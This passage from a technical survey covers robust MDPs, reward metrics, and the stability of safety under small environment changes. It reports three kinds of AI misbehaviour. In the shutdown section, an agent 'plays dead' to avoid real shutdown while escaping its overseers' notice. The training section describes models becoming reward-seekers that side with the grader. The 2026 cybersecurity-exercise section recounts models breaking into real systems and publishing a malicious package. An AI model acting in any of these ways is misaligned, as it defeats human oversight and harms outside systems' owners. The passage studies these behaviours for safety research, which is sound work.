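Two reward functions with a STARC distance of zero in one MDP can rank policies differently in another. At p = 0.1, a reward of 10 for each breakdown is equivalent to a reward of 1 for each fast step. At p = 0 the machine never breaks down, so fast earns no reward under the first function and slow is better, while fast is still better under the second. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with the transition probabilities of the environment where the policy will run, which works if one can sample from that environment.

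EPIC's bound still holds when the transitions change, but it compares policies that are both optimal for the new transitions. It therefore applies if an operator takes a learned reward to a new machine and retrains there, but not if the operator moves over a policy trained on the old machine.

The simulation lemma covers that case, since it allows both rewards and transitions to differ. But its reward term is the largest entry-by-entry gap, which shaping inflates. This can be corrected by replacing the learned reward, before applying the lemma, with whichever rescaled and shaped copy is closest to the intended reward. The copy has the same optimal policies in the model, so the bound on the loss still applies. If the operator plans with the fine for breakdowns in a model with p = 0, and p is really 0.1, undoing the shaping reduces the reward gap to zero, and the whole loss of 1.74 comes from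 the error in p. Bisimulation metrics, which combine rewards and transitions, need the same precaution because they put the machine with p = 0 at a distance of 10 from its shaped copy.

### Robust policies for uncertain rewards

Instead of measuring how far a learned reward is from the intended one, a designer can allow for a set of possible rewards and maximise the worst-case return over it. This is much easier than allowing for uncertain transitions. For a fixed policy, let d(s, a) be the visit frequency, the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. The return is then

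Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

which is linear in the rewards. Grand-Clément shows that, as a result, the set doesn't have to be rectangular. For any closed and bounded set, some policy with fixed action probabilities in each state is robust. For a finite list of possible rewards, or a polytope, a linear program finds it.

This assumes that the policy can't see the rewards it collects. If it can, remembering them may raise the guarantee, as memory did in the two-button example, unless the set of reward functions is convex.

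Uncertain rewards can be much harder to handle when transitions are uncertain too. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the methods for convex sets that are rectangular by state still work. If rewards do depend on it, computing the expected reward means multiplying uncertain probabilities by uncertain rewards, which can make a convex set of models non-convex. For example, if a probability and its reward rise together from 0 to 1, their product at the halfway point is 0.25, not 0.5. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard in general in this case, although the original set is convex and rectangular by state.

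### A penalty on concentrated visits

The worst case has a simple formula when the set is a ball around the nominal reward. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, consider all rewards whose Lp distance from the nominal reward is at most α. They prove that

worst-case return = nominal return − α‖d‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and ‖d‖_q is the Lq norm of the list of visit frequencies. For p = 2, q is also 2. The total of the visit frequencies is always 1/(1 − γ), so this norm is large when a policy keeps returning to a few states and actions, and small when its visits are spread out. The adversary has a limited budget of error and spends most of it where the policy goes most often.

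On the machine with p = 0, the policy that always chooses fast has only one nonzero visit frequency, which is 10. With α = 0.5, its nominal return is 10 and its penalty is 5, so its worst-case return is 5. Choosing fast 73% of the time lowers the nominal return to 9.20 but also lowers the penalty to 3.90, which raises the worst-case return to 5.30, the highest attainable.

The form of the penalty depends on which errors the designer links.

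| Limit on the reward error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Separate radius for each state and action | Σ d(s, a) α(s, a) |
| Separate radius for each state | Σ d(s) α(s) ‖π(· ∣ s)‖_q |
| One radius for all | α‖d‖_q |

With independent errors, the adversary can apply the full error in every state, so spreading visits over more states gives no protection. Suppose a robot patrols 25 rooms, visiting each with frequency 0.4, and has a nominal return of 8. If each room's reward can be off by 0.5 independently, the penalty is 5 and the worst-case return is 3. If the errors share one L2 budget of 0.5, the penalty is 1 and the worst-case return is 7. If the robot could instead stay at its dock for a guaranteed return of 5, it would stay there in the first case and patrol in the second. But as with transitions, a shared budget leaves out errors with a common cause, such as a flaw that lowers the reward in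 all 25 rooms by 0.5.

If reward errors are independent across states and actions and all have the same radius α, the worst case lowers every policy's return by α/(1 − γ). The robust policy is therefore the same as the nominal one, though its guaranteed return is lower.

The uncertainty set here is again a ball defined by entry-by-entry distance. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that any such ball contains shaped copies of the nominal reward, which rank all policies in the same order as the nominal reward does. Part of the uncertainty therefore doesn't affect which policy is chosen. Shaping the nominal reward doesn't change the robust policy either, because it shifts every worst-case return by the same amount. Rescaling does matter, because doubling all the rewards without doubling the ball's radius α halves the allowance for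 error relative to the rewards.

Because a shared budget isn't rectangular, the robust Bellman equation can underestimate the worst-case return. Gadot and colleagues instead compute the policy's visit frequencies, use them to find the worst-case rewards, and adjust the policy in small steps. They prove that after k steps, the shortfall from the best worst-case return is at most proportional to 1/k.

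In a small test problem, they drew 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors and averaged the worst 5% of returns. The policy built for a shared budget did better than one built for separate errors in each state, and its result depended less on the choice of radius. This test favoured the shared budget because the errors were correlated. They also trained policies for two simulated control tasks, a car on a hill and a four-legged robot, and then moved a penalised zone. When the zone was far from its training position, their method beat both ordinary training and training on randomly varied rewards.

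## Does a policy that is safe in one MDP stay safe in a similar one?

A small distance between two MDPs limits how much a policy's return can change from one to the other. For safety, people often want to limit the chance of specific events, such as a robot injuring someone or continuing to run after its owners try to switch it off. A bound on return limits the chance of these events only if the reward includes a large penalty for them.

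### Close in return, far apart in behaviour

If the policy is fixed and the MDP changes, total variation distance limits how much behaviour can change. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument applies to whole histories as well as to rewards. If no next-state distribution changes by more than 0.001 in total variation, the probability of any event within t steps changes by at most 1 − 0.999^t. That is 4.9 percentage points over 50 steps but 99.3 over 5,000, so the limit is of little use for a system that runs for a long time.

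Bisimulation distance leaves out everything that never affects the reward, so it doesn't limit how much behaviour can differ between two MDPs, even over a single step. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 per parcel and its route crosses an empty yard. If the yard becomes a playground, and collisions with children neither slow the robot nor reduce its reward, the new MDP is at distance zero from the old one.

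Behaviour can change even more abruptly if someone computes a new optimal policy for the new MDP, as the machine's switch from fast to slow showed. Suppose an overseer sees Down as a shutdown that has to come eventually, rather than a breakdown. The optimal policy reaches Down after about 21 steps on average at p = 0.047, but never reaches it at p = 0.048.

### Shutdown as a test of safety

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask when an agent that behaves safely stays safe when the MDP changes slightly. They focus on one sign of power-seeking in AI systems, resistance to shutdown. An agent that has shut down can't act, so an agent that wants power for almost any purpose has a reason to avoid shutdown. An agent that seeks power in other ways but accepts shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people could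 stop it once they noticed.

In their model, some states of the MDP are "safe", and once the process has entered them it can't leave. The modeller chooses the safe states. They could be all the states in which the agent has switched itself off, or only those in which it did so within five minutes, or without first launching copies of itself elsewhere.

If every reward is negative except at shutdown, where it is zero, an optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can. This agent is fairly safe but useless, so Gunter and colleagues want a result that also covers agents that do some work before shutting down.

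Call a policy ε-optimal if its return is less than ε below the best attainable return from every state. An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts. The policies here have no memory. The theorem is as follows:

If M is (N, ε)-safe, there is a δ > 0 such that M′ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe whenever

- the Hausdorff distance between M and M′ is below δ, and
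- every safe state of M′ is more than √δ away from every state of M′ that isn't safe.

The two MDPs can have different numbers of states, because the Hausdorff distance compares each state with its nearest counterpart. The theorem also holds if N + 1 is replaced by N plus any small amount, and if the tolerance is arbitrarily close to ε, but δ must then be smaller.

The machine with p = 0.02 is an example, with Down as the safe state. Always choosing fast returns 8.47 and stops after 50 steps on average. Always choosing slow never stops, but it returns only 7, so it isn't within 1 of the best. A policy that mixes the two can choose slow up to 71% of the time and still be within 1 of the best. At that limit, it takes about 174 steps on average to stop, so the machine is (175, 1)-safe. By the theorem, in every MDP that is close enough and meets the second condition, all policies within 0.5 of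 the best stop within 176 steps on average.

### What the conditions do

The theorem's assumption covers every near-optimal policy of M, not just the best one, because a small change in the MDP can change which policy is best. At p = 0.047, slow is only 0.03 worse than fast. The machine is therefore (N, ε)-safe only for ε below about 0.03, and the corresponding δ is too small to allow a change to p = 0.048. ε measures how far M is from the point where never stopping becomes attractive.

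The tolerance shrinks from ε to ε/2 because a policy's return differs slightly between the two MDPs. If a policy is within ε/2 of the best in M′, its counterpart in M may fall a little further short, but it stays within ε when δ is small. The assumption about M then limits how long that counterpart takes to stop.

The remaining step is to show that the policy takes about as long to stop in M′ as its counterpart does in M. Gunter and colleagues first merge the states of M that are at distance zero from each other, which changes neither the returns nor the longest stopping time. They then choose δ below half the smallest distance between any two of the resulting states, so that each state of M′ is close to exactly one of them. One state of M may split into several near-copies in M′, but M′ can't contain a new kind of state. The theorem is therefore unlikely to help if, for example, the real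 machine can overheat and the simulated one can't.

The next step is to limit how far the transition probabilities can differ. The bisimulation distance between matching states includes the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, so that distance is also roughly δ. Moving probability mass m between two states more than √δ apart adds more than m√δ to the Wasserstein distance, so at most about √δ of the mass can move that far. Without the second condition, a lot of mass could move from a safe state to a nearby unsafe one while barely changing the Wasserstein distance.

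The expected stopping time is the sum, over all steps k, of the probability that the process is still running at step k. If the process is certain to stop, this sum changes continuously with the transition probabilities, so it changes by at most 1 when δ is small enough.

The proof also assumes that the counterpart of a safe state is safe. The metric can't guarantee this, because it depends only on rewards and transition probabilities, not on which states the modeller has labelled safe.

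How small δ must be depends on M, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. In the machine example, the slowest policy's chance of stopping at each step, about 0.0057, can fall by only 0.00003 if the policy is to take at most one extra step. The proof guarantees only that a probability changes by at most √δ, so δ must be about 10⁻⁹, and p may change by less than one part in a billion. No experiment could measure p that precisely. Yet p could be anything from 0.008 to 0.034, and all policies within 0.5 of the best would still stop within 176 steps. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that a safe neighbourhood exists than for finding its size.

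### Playing dead

The theorem is false without the second condition. Gunter and colleagues prove this using a state that closely resembles shutdown but isn't. They call it "playing dead" and compare it to experiments in which digital organisms evolved similar behavior.

Suppose the machine with p = 0.02 has an extra state, Asleep, which it enters whenever it would have entered Down. In Asleep it can wait forever with no reward, or it can try to wake. Each step of trying gives a reward of 0.0001 and returns the machine to Up with probability 0.0001. A machine that tries to wake therefore sleeps for 10,000 steps on average, runs for about 50, and goes back to sleep, without ever shutting down.

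| | Original machine | Machine that can sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Best return from Up | 8.4746 | 8.4759 |
| Steps until it first stops working | 50 | 50 |
| Steps until real shutdown | 50 | never |

The distance between Asleep and Down is about 0.0086 in units of return, and the distance between the two Up states is even smaller. If the chance and the reward of waking are both a hundred times lower, the distances shrink about a hundredfold, and the machine still never shuts down. So no positive δ, however small, excludes every such machine.

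In this construction, every path that led to Down now leads to Asleep, so even the worst policy can't shut the machine down. This refutes the version of the theorem that lacks the second condition, but it doesn't show an agent choosing to avoid shutdown. A modified example does, in which the machine has two fast buttons that are identical in the original MDP. In the new MDP, one of them leads to Asleep and the other still leads to Down. The best policy presses the button that leads to Asleep, because its return is 0.0013 higher, and so it never shuts the machine down. A policy that always presses the other button is nearly as good and does shut it down. Since only some near-optimal policies in the new MDP shut the machine down, a guarantee for all of them fails.

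An overseer who watched the machine for 1,000 steps would probably not notice the difference, because a sleeping machine has about a 90% chance of staying asleep that long even if it tries to wake at every step. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone, since a slightly higher return is enough to make it behave this way.

The example works because the bisimulation metric measures differences in discounted reward, while an overseer who asks whether the machine will ever run again doesn't discount later events. After 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the weight of a reward to less than 0.00003. What a machine does when it wakes after 10,000 steps therefore adds practically nothing to the distance, and nearly all of the 0.0086 comes from the tiny reward for trying and the small chance of waking early. A discount factor closer to 1 would give later events more weight, but for any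 discount factor below 1, a long enough sleep makes the distance negligible.

One remedy is to make the distance reflect what the overseer cares about. According to Gunter and colleagues, the theorem also holds for any pseudometric that bounds differences in reward and in next-state distributions as the bisimulation metric does. One could therefore add a fixed amount to the distance between two states whenever one is safe and the other isn't. Asleep would then be at least that far from Down, however long the sleep. But this only moves the difficulty to labeling the states. Someone has to know that Asleep isn't a real shutdown before they can label it correctly, and the state is dangerous because it looks like one.

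### A fixed policy on slightly different inputs

A guarantee for near-optimal policies covers agents of any design, including very capable ones, if they come close to maximising a known reward. Gunter and colleagues think that agents will hardly ever be near-optimal for real-world goals, except perhaps in constrained settings such as chess. The guarantee also doesn't cover goal misgeneralisation.

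They therefore also study a single fixed policy, with language models in mind. The policy is the model, and its actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) it can produce. A state consists of an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input at some layer of the model) and facts about the world that the model doesn't receive. If a user words a request slightly differently than the testers did, the embedding and the model's output probabilities change slightly.

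Safety is now defined as the probability that the policy eventually reaches a safe state. This definition suits language models better than one that requires certainty, because language models give almost every output at least a tiny probability. Testers can also estimate safety by running the model many times, without a reward function or a bisimulation metric.

The new distance between two MDPs adds up two kinds of change:

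½ × |S| × b × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total absolute change in the transition probabilities)

Here |S| is the number of states, and b limits how fast the policy's action probabilities change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability of reaching a safe state falls by less than the distance times

1/(1 − λ) × ( 1 + 1/(1 − λ) ) × (number of safe states).

λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states where shutdown hasn't happened but is still possible. In the long run, it is the fraction of the probability in these states that remains in them after each step. The closer λ is to 1, the longer the process runs before it either shuts down or can no longer do so, and the more opportunities for a small error to matter.

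Suppose that at every step an agent shuts down with probability 0.09, gets stuck in an unsafe loop with probability 0.01, and otherwise continues. It eventually shuts down with probability 0.9. Here λ is 0.9 and the factor is 10 × 11 = 110, so a total change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 0.11. The largest actual decrease is 0.005, which happens when 0.0005 of probability moves from shutting down to getting stuck.

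A small change to the MDP can make a policy suddenly safer in this sense, though safety can fall only gradually. If the unsafe loop gains a one-in-a-million chance per step of leading to shutdown, the probability of eventual shutdown jumps from 0.9 to 1. This is consistent with the theorem, but a policy that enters the loop would still take a million steps on average to shut down.

For a language model, the embedding term is the larger problem. With 1,000 states and b = 1, moving every embedding by 0.001 makes the distance 500. If λ is 0.9 and there is one safe state, the bound becomes uninformative before the distance reaches 0.01. A real model has far more than 1,000 possible inputs, and Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that b may also be very large.

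A change in how often each starting input occurs is much easier to handle. The probability of reaching a safe state is an average over the starting inputs, so if 1% of the starting probability moves from some inputs to others already in the MDP, the probability of reaching a safe state changes by at most one percentage point.

The bound gets weaker as models become more capable, because a better model can notice smaller signs that it is in a test, even if testers choose inputs that resemble those in deployment. Its embeddings of test inputs and real inputs then lie further apart. Researchers can measure this separation directly, but they can't do the same for facts that the model never receives and that affect what its actions do in the world.

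### How much eventual shutdown is worth

Even a perfect guarantee of eventual shutdown would be a weak form of safety, because nothing in the definition limits what the agent does before it stops. Gunter and colleagues show this by giving every action in an MDP an extra 1/N chance of leading to shutdown. For large N this barely changes the MDP, yet every policy now stops within N steps on average. If N is a million and each step takes a second, the agent can run for an average of about twelve days.

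An agent can also resist shutdown for a while and still meet the definition. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt have proposed a stricter standard, "shutdown instructability". It requires that the agent always shuts down when someone asks, that shutting down is never harmful, and that the agent makes sure people ask whenever they would be better off if it shut down. The last requirement rules out an agent that keeps its overseers happy by misleading them. Gunter and colleagues don't prove stability for this standard, but they suggest that future work might.

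The Hausdorff distance also takes a lot of computation. For two MDPs with 1,000 states each and five actions, each sweep takes nearly 10¹⁷ operations in the worst case. If all transitions are deterministic, a sweep takes 5 million, because there is no transport problem to solve. For most realistic models, then, nobody could check whether the first theorem applies, even if its δ were of a useful size.

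### High return in many MDPs

A guarantee for one MDP covers only very similar MDPs, so designers might instead train a policy in many different MDPs and hope that if it behaves well in all of them, it will also behave well in a new one. The experiments with the mouse and the cheese offer some support for this, but only when some of the training mazes separated the right goal from the wrong one.

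Adding more MDPs doesn't help unless they include such separating cases. Suppose one policy tries to do what its designers want, and another works out what the grader will reward and does that. If the grader is right in every training MDP, both policies have the same return in all of them, and so the same average, worst case and regret. No criterion based on return can distinguish them. They differ only in an MDP where the grader makes mistakes or where something valuable goes unrewarded.

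More varied training may even favour the second policy. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

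The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule, similar to natural selection, for how reinforcement learning changes a language model's behaviours. One batch of training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to its current frequency multiplied by its reward advantage. The report uses this rule to predict the gains from training and compares the predictions with the results of 318 training runs. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict the gains, but that frequency could change dramatically, and including the reward advantage made the predictions more accurate.

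A rough calculation with this rule shows why variety could matter. Suppose there are K kinds of task, each with its own trick that earns extra reward, and the model starts out using the right trick 1% of the time. Reward-seeking earns the same extra reward on every kind of task, but the model starts out doing it only 0.01% of the time. If each batch contains one kind of task, a given trick gets a push of 0.01 in one batch out of K, while reward-seeking gets a push of 0.0001 in every batch. Reward-seeking therefore spreads first only if K is above 100. With fewer kinds of task, the tricks spread first, and reward-seeking then has no advantage because the model already earns the extra reward. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the threshold rises to K = 1,000.

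The toy model in *Physics of RL* has the same pattern. Enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

These calculations assume that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between tasks and that the tricks don't transfer at all. Careful reasoning and an honest attempt to follow the instructions also transfer, so variety in the training tasks favours them, along with reward-seeking, over narrow tricks. Which of these strategies becomes dominant depends on how common each is at the start and on whether some training tasks reward one but not the others.

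The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect in the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers. This kind of training therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but there may still be a threshold, like the one in the toy model, that Olmo's training didn't reach.

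A difference between two environments can matter greatly for safety even if it doesn't affect the reward, as tests that went wrong in 2026 show. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

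Anthropic doesn't describe the exercise in terms of MDPs, but the intended version and the one that ran can be treated as two MDPs with the same goal and the same measure of success. An attack on an outside computer is harmless in the first but harms the computer's owner in the second. If the score depends only on finding the text, a distance based on reward doesn't measure that harm.

The models did have evidence of the difference. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

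In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training. In a separate test, adding more environments designed to teach good conduct made biased reasoning less common, which suggests that what the extra environments reward matters as well as how many there are.

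## Can robust policies be learned, and how do they fare in tests?

The algorithms for computing a robust policy start from a known nominal MDP. A learner has to estimate that MDP from samples, and it also has to do well in other MDPs from which it has no samples. Whether this takes more data than ordinary learning depends mostly on the shape of the uncertainty set.

### How many samples a robust policy takes

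*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes a simulator of the nominal MDP that can sample a next state for any state and action. The learner draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and runs robust value iteration on the estimated MDP. It succeeds if its policy's worst-case return from every state is within ε of the highest worst-case return any policy can achieve.

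With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary learning takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. With a total variation ball of radius σ around each next-state distribution, the number is

SA / ( (1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, σ) × ε² ),

which is never larger. Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better.

The saving comes from what the adversary does to the values. After every action it can send at least a share σ of the probability to the worst state. Let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest worst-case values of any state under some policy. Then

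V_max ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − σ)V_max + σV_min],

and subtracting V_min, which is at least γV_min, gives

V_max − V_min ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)).

At γ = 0.9, values can differ by up to 10 without an adversary, but by only 5.26 with σ = 0.1 and 1.82 with σ = 0.5. An error in a transition probability matters less when the next states are closer in value, so a smaller range reduces the data needed. Shi and colleagues' proof relies on a slightly looser bound on this range. The saving in data is large only when the adversary is strong, and a policy for σ = 0.5 guards against half of all transitions going wrong.

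Learning with a chi-squared ball of radius 1, by contrast, takes about SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, and Shi and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer.

| Uncertainty set | Samples relative to ordinary learning, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total variation, radius 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 10 | 100 |

These ratios leave out constants, so they show only how the requirements scale. For chi-squared radii above about 1/(1 − γ)³, the requirement grows in proportion to the radius. At intermediate radii, the proven upper and lower bounds still differ by powers of the horizon.

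The machine example illustrates a likely reason why chi-squared is harder. If the nominal drop probability after fast is q, a chi-squared ball of radius σ allows any p up to q + √(σq(1 − q)), which is 0.11 for q = 0.01 and σ = 1. Fast then has a worst-case return of 5.04. Slow never drops in the nominal MDP, so its worst-case return stays at 7 and it is the better choice. But there is a 75% chance that 29 trials of fast include no drop. In that case the learner estimates q = 0, its ball contains only p = 0, and it picks fast with a computed worst case of 10. With a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the same mistake would lower the largest allowed p only from 0.11 to 0.10.

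By a rough calculation, the error in a small probability q after n trials is about √(q/n), so ordinary learning estimates the probability of a rare event with little absolute error. The square root in the chi-squared formula turns this into an error of about ½√(σ/n) in the worst-case probability p, however small q is. Because this error carries through to the return, the number of trials needed grows with the fourth power of the horizon instead of the third.

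If the data come from a fixed dataset instead of a simulator, the same rates hold with SA replaced by 1/μ, where μ is the share of the data on the least-covered state-action pair. If that pair makes up 0.01% of the data, the guarantee requires as many samples as it would for a problem with 10,000 pairs and a simulator. If any pair has no data, the guarantee no longer holds.

Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give the first such bounds for the long-run average reward per step, which has no discount factor. For Kullback–Leibler balls and a family that includes chi-squared, their algorithms need about SAt²/ε² samples, where t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the nominal process's state barely depends on where it started. Ordinary learning needs about SAt/ε² samples.

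The bound requires a small radius and a nominal MDP in which the starting state's influence fades over time under every policy. The machine example shows why some such condition is necessary. The "always fast" policy averages a reward of 1 per step at p = 0 but 0 at any positive p, because the machine eventually goes Down and stays there. An arbitrarily small error in p can therefore remove the entire average reward.

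### States the learner never sees

A learner with a simulator can start in any state. If it must instead play each episode from the beginning, it visits only the states that the nominal MDP leads to, and the worst MDP in the set may lead to others.

Suppose the nominal p is 0, so the learner never visits Down, but the set allows p up to 0.1 after fast. Slow is the robust choice if the reward in Down is 0, but a reward of 0.9 per step there gives fast a worst-case return of 9.53 and makes it the robust choice. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so no amount of interaction can reveal which action is robust.

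*ORVIT* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, AAAI 2026) calls this the information deficit and compares the assumptions used to get around it. Miao Lu and colleagues (2024) work with total variation balls and assume, for example, that there are fail states or that the lowest robust value is zero. The learner can then compute the worst case without visiting the worst state. In the machine example, the learner would have to know in advance that a state like Down gives no reward.

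Yiting He and colleagues (2025) replace that assumption with a limit on how many times more often an agent visits any state in the worst-case MDP than in the nominal one. When the nominal p is 0, this ratio is infinite for Down, so their guarantee doesn't cover the machine either.

Ghosh and colleagues avoid both assumptions by using chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler balls, whose MDPs allow only transitions that are possible in the nominal MDP. Before each episode, their algorithm estimates the nominal MDP from counts and computes robust values, which assume the worst MDP in the ball. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, then follows the policy that looks best.

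After about H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² steps, the algorithm finds a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. Here H is the episode length, σ is the chi-squared radius, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. No online learner can improve on this number of steps by more than logarithmic factors.

The Kullback–Leibler result is weaker. It assumes a smallest positive transition probability, and the bound contains the factor exp(2H²), which exceeds 10⁸⁶ for episodes of only ten steps. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this factor to the difficulty of the problem, but their lower bound doesn't contain it. The exponential bound is clearly far too pessimistic for their tests on a gambling problem and a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, with episodes of 40 and 80 steps, where the algorithm had lower regret than both an ordinary learner and He and colleagues' method within 2,000 episodes.

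An earlier version, *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (2025), states that the problem of rarely visited states doesn't arise with these sets. This is true by construction for states that the nominal MDP can't reach, but learning is easier only because the guarantee covers less.

States that are merely rare still take time to find. If the nominal p is 0.001, a chi-squared ball of radius 1 allows p up to 0.033, but the learner must try the fast action 1,000 times on average to see one drop.

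### Close MDPs that are hard to learn together

Malik, Li and Ravikumar proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) that a learner may be unable to find one policy for all the MDPs in a set in a reasonable time, even if it can sample from every one of them, they are close to one another, and each is easy to solve.

The MDPs considered here have H steps, no discounting and a total reward of at most 1. If their rewards and transition probabilities differ by much less than 1/H per step, the problem is trivial because, by the simulation lemma, a good policy for one MDP is good for all. The problem becomes hard when the differences reach about 1/H, because their effects can then add up to the whole reward over an episode.

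Their condition, Weak Proximity, limits these differences and also requires that a single policy be nearly optimal in every MDP from the starting state. In addition, a known algorithm solves each MDP quickly, and a simulator answers queries about any state. Even so, Malik and colleagues construct families of MDPs in which any learner needs a number of queries of the order of

min(Aᴴ, 2ᵈ)

to get within 1/4 of the best average return, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵.

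The shared policy is hard to learn because solving one MDP gives little information about it. In one illustration, a robot faces several tasks, each of which it can complete at any of several goals, but only one goal is common to all the tasks. A learner can easily find a goal that completes one task, but it will probably not be the common one. In the hard construction, each sequence of actions is a separate path through a tree, and the learner has to search a large share of the paths to find the one that works in every MDP.

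Malik and colleagues measure average return, but their result also applies to minimax regret. A policy with a regret of at most 1/4 in every MDP has an average regret of at most 1/4, so finding such a policy is at least as hard as finding one that only meets the average bound. The result also applies to worst-case return if the best attainable return is the same in every MDP.

Strong Proximity removes the obstacle, at least when all the MDPs share the same deterministic transitions. It requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state, including states that policy would never visit. The learner can then build a path one step at a time. At each step it samples some MDPs, tries every action, finds the return each MDP's best policy could get from the next state, and keeps the action with the highest average.

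A fork in a road shows what Strong Proximity adds to Weak Proximity. After a right turn, one route gives a reward of 1 in every MDP. After a left turn, one route gives 1 in half of the MDPs and a second gives 1 in the other half. The best policy for each MDP gets 1 after either turn, so the average over these policies is 1 for both turns. But a single policy that turns left averages only 0.5. Weak Proximity allows this fork, but Strong Proximity rules it out because no single policy is optimal in every MDP after a left turn.

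With two actions, 50 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the procedure needs about 200 million trials, which is feasible in a fast simulator. The rewards may differ between MDPs by any amount, so an entry-by-entry distance is a poor guide here to how hard learning will be. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the MDPs to share deterministic transitions is a severe restriction. They expect the exact dividing line to lie between the two conditions.

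### Low regret under many shifts

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent that adapts well to many changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, that is, which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. The changes are interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value, and random mixtures of interventions.

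The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an operator makes a single decision. Fast gains 1 if a bearing is sound and loses 1 if it is worn, while slow gains nothing. The bearing is worn with an unknown probability q. Now suppose that, with probability λ, someone swaps in a worn bearing. The average gain from fast is

(1 − λ)(1 − 2q) − λ.

An agent without regret switches from fast to slow where this reaches zero. If it switches at λ = 1/3, then q must be 1/4. So anyone who knows the payoffs and can watch the agent under every such shift can work out the probability q.

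Other interventions reveal the direction of cause and effect. Hot casings may often contain worn bearings because heat causes wear or because wear causes heat. If someone cools the casing, an agent can choose well only if it has learned which is true. When the agent has some regret, its switching points are less exact, and for small regret the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret.

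The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the decision doesn't affect the other variables that matter for the payoff. It also requires a very rich set of shifts and allows the agent a different policy for each, so it doesn't apply to maximin in general. For the machine with p between 0 and 0.1, the robust policy is to always choose slow, and an operator can follow it knowing only that range. Achieving low regret requires more knowledge than achieving a good worst case, because slow has a regret of 3 if p is 0.

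### Approximating the adversary with neural networks

Robust value iteration stores a separate value for each state, which is impossible for a simulated robot whose joints can take any angle. Deep reinforcement learning instead represents the policy and values with neural networks, and must then approximate the adversary too. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) reviews the main approaches.

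Adversarial training trains the policy network alongside a second network, the adversary. In Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), from 2017, the adversary applies forces to the simulated body while the policy learns to move it. In other methods, the adversary disturbs the policy's actions. The two networks improve in turn by small steps, and they can settle at a point where no small change helps either one, even though the policy is not robust. A 2020 method trains a population of adversaries to make this less likely.

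M2TD3, from 2022, searches over physical parameters directly. Its value network takes the simulator's parameters as an extra input, so the method can estimate which friction or mass would most reduce the current policy's return and train against that. Domain randomisation draws the parameters at random, without an adversary, and trains for average return.

Regularisation replaces the adversary with a penalty or bonus in the objective. For example, the penalty on concentrated visits is exactly equivalent to optimising worst-case return over a ball of possible rewards. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved in 2022 that a bonus for random actions, already part of the common algorithm Soft Actor-Critic, also makes a policy robust to some changes in the MDP. The bonus requires little extra computation, but its form determines the uncertainty set, which may not contain the errors the designer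 is worried about.

Zouitine and colleagues' own method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), alternates between ordinary training and a search for a bad MDP. On the machine it works as follows:

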